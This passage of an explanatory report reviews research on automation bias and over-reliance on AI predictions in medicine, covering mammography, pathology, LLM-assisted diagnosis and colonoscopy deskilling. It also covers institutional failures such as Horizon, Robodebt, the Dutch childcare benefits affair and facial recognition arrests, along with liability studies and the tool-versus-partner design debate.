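In the other four combinations, the person and the model agree from the start, so we can't learn anything about reliance from these cases. If a doctor diagnoses a tumour, the model predicts the same and she keeps her answer, she may be trusting the model, herself or both. If she changes her answer after the model agrees with it, she isn't relying on the model or herself.

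Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer. It matters whether a doctor would have missed the cancer anyway or gave up a correct diagnosis because of the model.

Researchers combine the four outcomes into two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

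$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{overreliance}}$$

These are the $a$ and $b$ of the 1,000-case example. Someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never changes their answer has the reverse. A single average would hide this difference, and a design change can easily raise one ratio while lowering the other. For example, in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with another style of explanation, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

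The measure ignores cases where the person and the model make the same mistake, even though a doctor may be less likely to ask a colleague when the model confirms a wrong diagnosis. Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because people commit themselves before they see the advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) point out in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that in most real use the recommendation comes first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them asked for a first answer before showing the advice. Experiments on professionals deserve particular attention because 20 of the 22 recruited novices.

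### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Research on it began with aircraft cockpits. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students run a simulated flight, watching gauges and responding to events. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but every student could also see the gauges, which were always accurate.

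Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while students with it responded to only 59%. Psychologists call it an omission error when people miss something because the system didn't alert them. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time. Acting on a wrong recommendation is called a commission error.

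Radiologists make errors similar to those of students in a simulator, despite having far more training and more at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions for ten practice mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

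| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large, but the suggestions may not have caused all of it. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong on their own. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience probably protects people from bad advice, though it may also help more with difficult images.

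AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the ten readers worked in the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

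On healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, by contrast, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers seem to have dismissed false prompts fairly well and to have made mistakes mainly when prompts were missing (omission errors). But they may also have become less willing to recall women for further tests by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity too. Some of the drop in sensitivity may therefore have had nothing to do with the missing prompts.

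In other experiments, people accepted wrong predictions at different rates. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received wrong advice without an explanation overrode it in only 40% of cases. A single rate would be surprising, since some errors are much easier to spot than others.

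### The 7% in the pathology experiment

Most of these errors were artificial. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used mistakes made by a working model. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task, this time seeing the model's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

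The experts made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, they changed their answer to agree with the model, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a correct answer 38 times. The paper's automation bias rate of 7% comes from those 38 cases.

This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all 560 estimates. The experts could only switch from a correct answer to a wrong one in cases where they had been right and the model was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, they would have switched in 25% of them. However, people's estimates vary from day to day, so the experts might have changed some of the 38 answers anyway. No group repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many.

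The model still reduced the experts' average error, from about 14 percentage points to 12. But it also moved slightly more estimates to the wrong side of the 25% cut-off than to the right side. Whether it improved the experts' work depends on whether the laboratory needs an accurate percentage or needs to know which side of the cut-off the true value is on.

The experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was correct. The paper's description of automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible therefore fits them poorly. A person can treat a model's prediction as one fallible opinion among others and still abandon a right answer because of it.

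### When the evidence contradicts the model

An expert looking at a single image can use only that image to judge whether the model is wrong. Vinas and colleagues gave doctors much more evidence. They told 105 doctors that an AI system had classified each of 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. For each patient, the doctors decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients given the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those not given it.

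The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The second rating is almost right, so the doctors had learned something from the results, but they hadn't learned that the labels were useless. On average, each doctor withheld the drug from about ten more patients in the group with the worse label, which would mean about five fewer recoveries.

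In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

Only part of this error comes from the AI. People often believe in a useless treatment if most patients get better anyway, so the doctors might have overrated this one even without labels. The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups. It is also unclear whether the result depends on a machine. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in experiments that, unlike the new ones, did not explicitly attribute the classification to AI.

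The doctors' behaviour also has a reasonable defence, which the researchers raise. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These doctors knew nothing about the invented disease, and nobody had told them that the system was untested. But this defence is stronger for their first few decisions than for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results.

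Language models add a further difficulty because they give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, although all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

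The gap overstates how many doctors the errors misled. Good advice presumably helped the comparison group, so a doctor who noticed all three errors would still have had less help than the doctors in that group. With a third group that received no advice, researchers could measure the harm of bad advice separately from the loss of good advice.

### Why people accept wrong predictions

Doctors don't expect to behave this way. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of the doctors and trainees surveyed said that a doctor who disagreed with an AI system would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. These answers may well be sincere, but the question assumes that the doctor already disagrees, and someone who sees the model's answer first may never form a different opinion.

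The usual name for this is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a piece of information that one has already seen. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice,

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the model's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier judgement and 0.44 to the model's.

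A sensible person might give the model's estimate a weight of about a half, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves accuracy. The evidence for a bias is that the experts also moved towards the model's estimate when it was worse than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they had some sense of which advice was poor, but they could not be certain and did not disregard it.

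People also anchor on wrong advice from other people. In *Do as AI say* (2021), doctors who received wrong advice about chest X-rays made less accurate diagnoses whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. This suggests that some of what people call automation bias is the effect of hearing a wrong answer, and that replacing the model with a confident colleague wouldn't remove it.

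Another explanation is that people save effort by relying on the system to search for them. Chen's team tracked the readers' eyes to test this. When readers used the AI tool on cancers that it had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences are in the predicted direction but tiny next to a fall in sensitivity of 32 percentage points. The readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, which would be a failure of judgement more than of attention.

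Time pressure seems to make people rely on the model somewhat more. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images, and the average weight that experts gave the model's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. These wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and so much variation between them, this difference could easily be chance. A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the time pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

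Experience helps people resist wrong predictions if it is experience of the task. In the pathology experiment, each step up in years of practice (from under 5 to 5–10, then 10–15 and over 15) lowered the weight of the advice by about 0.06. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. Vinas's doctors averaged more than ten years in practice, but the disease was fictitious, so none of them had experience of it, and they behaved much like the internet users. Confidence is a less reliable guide, because pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied on the model slightly less, while those who felt surer of their estimates with AI relied on it more.

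Rare errors are probably harder to catch, because every correct prediction gives people another reason to stop checking. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study probably built up trust, but Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison group that started with errors. None of the experiments on professionals described here tested this directly by varying the error rate while keeping the cases the same.

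It also matters whether the errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can learn to recognise systematic errors but that nobody can pick out random ones. But people may not notice a pattern even when there is one. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people use a tool to distinguish between colds, flu and dengue fever. One version was trained on data with too many dengue cases. This is a clear example of a systematic error, yet it made participants worse at judging when to rely on the tool. With the version trained on balanced data, their judgement improved over time.

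Poor feedback is perhaps the most serious cause, because it prevents people from correcting the others. The doctors in Vinas's study had unusually good feedback, but their own decisions distorted it. They gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the doctors left an average of only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

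That excuse is weaker in the experiment with the useless drug. The doctors treated about 11 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients, who recovered at the same rate as the 19 left untreated. The doctors still rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47 out of 100, so clear feedback did not help much when people weren't looking for the right comparison.

Feedback in practice is usually worse. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear about it for years, and Chen's team used three years of follow-up to confirm that a mammogram was normal.

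### From planted errors to ordinary work

The error rates in these experiments are much higher than those most professionals encounter. Three in ten suggestions were wrong in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, and 28 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking study involved a wrong AI result. Researchers need many errors to measure their effect with only ten or 28 participants. But frequent errors should make people suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily someone accepts a wrong prediction from a system that has been right for months.

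Other features of the experiments, however, may make people more likely to follow a wrong prediction than they would be in practice. No patient suffers when a participant is careless, and participants usually lack the medical history and second opinions that could expose an error. *Do as AI say* used only eight cases and a web page that could not reproduce the risk of a real decision. Its doctors were also mostly less experienced, which may have made them more dependent on advice. It would be unwise to treat any of the percentages above as an estimate of what happens in a hospital.

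Even an accurate figure for how well people do when the prediction is wrong wouldn't settle whether a system does harm, because wrong predictions may be rare. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the AI tool marks 50 of the cancers and misses ten. If Chen's figures applied, readers would find about seven of those ten without AI and four with it. The tool would make up for those three lost detections if it raised the readers' detection rate among the other 50 by a little over six percentage points. Such a gain is possible. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists read mammograms more accurately with AI and paid more attention to suspicious areas.

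So a reader can suffer from automation bias and still do better with the tool than without it. But the three women whose cancers she would otherwise have found are still harmed. Screening programmes should at least count such missed cancers separately, because an overall detection rate would hide them and lowering the tool's threshold might prevent some of them. Chen's team recommends that developers prioritise reducing missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. But extra prompts take time. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case without prompts and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

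### Do people lose the skill to notice errors?

All of these experiments test people over a few hours or weeks. A person who relies on a model for years might become worse at the task itself, and so less able to notice when the model is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

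The result fits a loss of skill, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The results with AI also support the critics, because doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their skills had declined too much for the AI to make up the difference, or something else had lowered detection in both groups.

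Three months is also a short time to forget how to do something one has done 2,000 times. The doctors may, more plausibly, have got used to waiting for the system to highlight growths and searched less actively when it was off, much as the students in the flight simulator missed events that the aid did not flag. A doctor could probably reverse such a change of habit faster than a real loss of skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it, test both groups unaided, and test them again after a period without AI.

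Trainees face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna calls for particular care in preparing young radiologists. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. Giving trainees AI from their first day may improve their results immediately, but they will have fewer chances to learn to recognise cancer without its help.

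## What has happened when organisations treated computer outputs as correct?

An organisation that assumes its computer is right can repeat a mistake thousands of times and leave the people it harms to prove the error. This happened in four well-documented cases, only two of which involved machine learning.

| Case | Kind of software | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, UK | Ordinary accounting software | Branch accounts, some of which falsely showed money missing |
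| Robodebt, Australia | A fixed rule | The amount a benefit recipient supposedly owed |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Machine learning, alongside harsh fixed rules | A risk score that helped officials choose which claims to check |
| Facial recognition arrests, US | Machine learning | Photographs of people who looked like a suspect |

### Horizon

Self-employed subpostmasters run most of Britain's post office branches. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually treated the gap as a real loss, demanded the money from the subpostmaster and in many cases prosecuted. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

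The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. The rise alone doesn't prove that Horizon was faulty, because a new accounting system might expose thefts that the old one missed. But it should have prompted someone to check whether so many subpostmasters were stealing.

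The Post Office had many other warnings. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the magazine told the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. In 2015 the Post Office sacked Second Sight, the independent firm investigating the complaints. It later spent more than £100 million fighting subpostmasters in court, and lost. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls.

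A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports the inquiry's findings that around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted, at least 59 contemplated suicide, and there is a "real possibility" that 13 killed themselves because of what had happened to them. Many others were never prosecuted but used their savings to repay money that had never gone missing.

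Parliament quashed the convictions together in May 2024, through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. Reviewing each case would have taken years, so ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who had stolen. The Post Office has paid over £1.2 billion in compensation to 9,100 people, according to its statement *We apologise unreservedly*. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the five remaining volumes of the inquiry's findings were "still some months away" from being ready. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for these volumes before recommending any charges.

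### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made Horizon's errors unusually hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. The Post Office had argued for repeal.

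Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly, though a party can rebut this with evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it was working.

The presumption that computers work correctly seems reasonable in general, since most computer records are accurate and trials would take far too long if someone had to prove that every till and telephone worked. It failed in the Horizon cases because the defendants couldn't produce the evidence they needed to challenge it. A subpostmaster could show the court an unexplained shortfall, but the prosecution called that shortfall theft. The fault logs and the software belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. A member of the House of Lords, writing in Computer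 Weekly's *The Data Bill*, describes the result as putting the burden of proof on "those least able to provide it". The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but in many cases the shortfall was most of its case, and the presumption allowed courts to accept the shortfall as real.

The government sought views on reform from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it after the minister hinted at a compromise, and she returned in March with a redrafted version. By then peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, objected in the March debate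 that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

Parallel Parliament lists five votes for that day, none of them on computer evidence, and the Bill became law on 8 May 2026. The presumption therefore still appears to be in force in October 2026, with any new safeguard left to the rules of procedure. The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office still seemed to be arguing that the computer cannot be wrong.

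The delay is partly because the old law, section 69, would be a poor replacement. The Ministry of Justice points out that it could now cover text messages and social media posts. The ministry would prefer to limit reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and leave out material that a device merely records. It also wants to exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result too, so the distinction between generated and recorded evidence is less clear than it seems.

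A machine learning model can be wrong even when it is working properly, so an engineer will find no fault to explain the error. If someone proved that the computer was operating correctly, as section 69 required, a court would still learn very little about whether the model's prediction was true.

A proposed rule for American federal courts would address this more directly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) drafted Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony. The evidence would have to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. The committee reviewed it again in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

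### Robodebt

In 2016 the Australian government automated much of its search for overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software compared the yearly income in a person's tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

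Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits in the second half. Averaged over the whole year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have left A$13,000 unreported. The debt is false even though the tax record and the arithmetic are correct. To disprove such a debt, people in her position had to find old payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier. Officials had previously done more of this checking, and the savings came partly from making recipients do it.

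Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated in this way. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, reached the same conclusion in several decisions in 2017. The government continued to calculate debts this way and did not appeal against his decisions, which would have put the question before a court. It conceded that the law did not allow such debts only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient.

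The government had claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in 2023, found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

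### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance and can reclaim later. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past claims to give each new claim a risk score, and officials checked the claims with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the official who checked a claim received no information about why its score was high.

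Most of the damage came from what the authority did after the model produced a score, which was not itself a finding of fraud. If parents had failed to pay a small part of the childcare fees themselves or could not document a cost, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Parents had to prove they had been entitled to the money, and many never learned which document was missing. The model selected only some of the victims. Investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies on suspicion and stopped payments to the parents who used them.

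The algorithm was therefore not the main cause of the affair, though it probably made the discrimination worse and harder to detect. If officials check foreign parents' claims more often, they will find more mistakes in them. A model that learns from those results will then seem to have been right about foreign parents.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the Dutch tax authority over its treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. That year one of the authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised internally that it had acted wrongly. The highest administrative court still upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament, and the government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million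 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. Police use it to try to identify people in images such as a shop's security video. The software returns a set of candidates ranked by similarity.

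In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image of the thief to an old driving licence photo of Williams. A detective then showed a line-up including that photo to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen the theft only on video.

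The line-up is not independent confirmation of the software's match. If police search ten million photographs with software that wrongly matches one stranger in a million, they should expect about ten false matches, even if the thief is not in the database, and each will be of someone who looks like him. A witness who then picks the lookalike out of a line-up is repeating the software's mistake. Useful confirmation has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone record or an alibi.

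In Williams's case, unlike in Horizon, the police had a written warning. The document reporting the match said in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give grounds for an arrest. The detective's investigation nevertheless added almost nothing to the match. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by the US standards agency NIST, had already found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. Williams is Black, as are most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested in this way.

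Hardly anyone has reliable totals for wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, because police often don't disclose that they used it. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight. It had also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Eight is far fewer than the number of Horizon victims, but it includes only known cases, and nobody can calculate an error rate without the number of searches. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based solely on a match or on a line-up that directly followed one.

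### What ordinary software can show about predictions

Horizon and Robodebt are weak evidence about how often machine learning is wrong. Horizon was an accounting system, so every transaction had a correct answer, and engineers could in principle find and fix the fault that produced a wrong one. Robodebt's rule was simple enough to check with a calculator. Neither system gave a confidence score, so they also can't show whether officials would have been more careful with a result marked "70% likely".

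The two cases are much better evidence about organisations. In both, the organisation could act on the output before anyone had checked it, and the person affected needed information that was old or held by someone else. Complaints reached people who would have had to admit an expensive mistake. None of this depends on how the software works, and the same things happened to Dutch parents.

These cases are scandals, not typical results. Computers produce millions of correct bank balances and tax bills every day, which is a good reason to accept many outputs by default. But a low error rate would not have helped Seema Misra. A system that handles ten million accounts and is right 99.99% of the time will still get 1,000 wrong, and the people affected need a way to be believed. Machine learning makes this need greater because there may be no faulty line of code for an expert witness to find.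 Appeals and records of what a system did can help, provided that the person appealing can see the records.

### Liability for disagreeing

The threat of a lawsuit can make professionals afraid to overrule a prediction, though it might also make them check it more carefully. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 mock jurors an invented case in which a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain, although an AI system had correctly flagged the scan. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

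The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes two groups of jurors who read about the same mistake and injury. One group read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and nearly 75% of them decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The other group read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it, and 53% of them decided the same.

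According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 56.3% of mock jurors in an earlier experiment by the same team sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The difference was not significant. Jurors therefore seem about as likely to side against a radiologist who read the scan twice as against one who worked without AI, although comparing separate experiments is risky.

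These results give radiologists an incentive to treat every AI alarm as true and order another test. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an alarm looks worse to a jury than one who never had the AI. Dismissing a false alarm earns no credit, because a healthy patient doesn't sue. If the condition is rare, most of the extra tests would be unnecessary. When the AI flags nothing, jurors seem, if anything, slightly more forgiving of a missed bleed, even though missing prompts seemed to do more harm than false ones in Chen's mammogram study.

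Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer found a similar asymmetry in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting its advice gave doctors no comparable protection. Mock jurors in both studies worked from short written descriptions, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors, so the percentages aren't reliable forecasts of real verdicts, though the findings could still make doctors cautious.

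Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how jurors judged cases in which a radiologist and an AI had both missed a bleed. The share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when jurors were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. This seems fair to a radiologist who faced a difficult scan, but it could also encourage radiologists to use an accurate system's negative results to protect themselves from blame.

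Asking for two readings is also useful outside court, because it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI. But it takes longer, and Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, told AJMC (2026) that each practice would have to weigh the time against the legal protection. It also may not produce the most accurate decisions. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did slightly better when they consulted the model first, though they were working on written cases rather than scans. A hospital could therefore choose the order that looks better to a jury even if the other order finds more disease.

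### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the failure. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. After years of automated flying, the pilots had little practice in handling the confusing situation that followed. Much of the public discussion was about their errors.

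The pilots did make errors, which Elish doesn't deny, and a critic could say her argument gives careless professionals an excuse. The radiologist in the mock trial had the scan, the AI's warning and the authority to act on it, so holding such a person responsible is not obviously unfair. Responsibility is better judged by whether a person had the time, information and power to prevent the error than by who was nearest to it. An official who has a long queue of claims and gets a risk score without reasons lacks the time and information. Some laws on automated systems require a human to approve each decision, but that requirement alone would not provide either.

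Subpostmasters could not inspect Horizon, repair it or refuse to use it, yet the courts held them responsible for its errors and treated them as thieves. Suppliers are usually much better protected. According to the article on the Data Bill, suppliers commonly refuse in their contracts to promise that a program will be free of errors, so a supplier could disclaim the same reliability that a court would presume at trial. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment towards the cost of supporting the subpostmasters.

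## Should the machine be treated as a tool or as a partner?

Designers have argued since the 1960s about whether to build computers as tools or as partners, and their choice can affect how much people trust a prediction. A doctor checks a thermometer that gives an odd reading, but she may give a trusted colleague the benefit of the doubt. People did not see Horizon as a colleague, but newer software can seem like one because it answers in sentences, learns what its user likes and carries out tasks by itself.

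### From Licklider to the 1997 debates

In 1960, using a computer often meant taking a fully specified problem to a programmer and waiting days for a printout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a much closer relationship, which he compared to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other. He had recorded his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as plotting graphs and converting other people's results into comparable units. He argued that a computer could take over this work. It could also help him formulate problems, if he could think with it as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

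Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart described a similar ambition in more practical terms in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen. The architect enters walls and floors, and the computer redraws the building and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole combination of a trained person, equipment, language and working methods, not just the equipment.

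Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the modern dispute to these two works but overstates the contrast between them, with Licklider proposing an equal partner and Engelbart a tool. Licklider expected the computer to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern matching, and he left goals, final judgements and very rare situations to people. Engelbart gave the computer a human role, calling it the architect's "clerk". Tong argues more convincingly that developers today who think they are building a tool tend to work on control and explanation, while those who think they are building a partner may put more effort into autonomy and fluent conversation.

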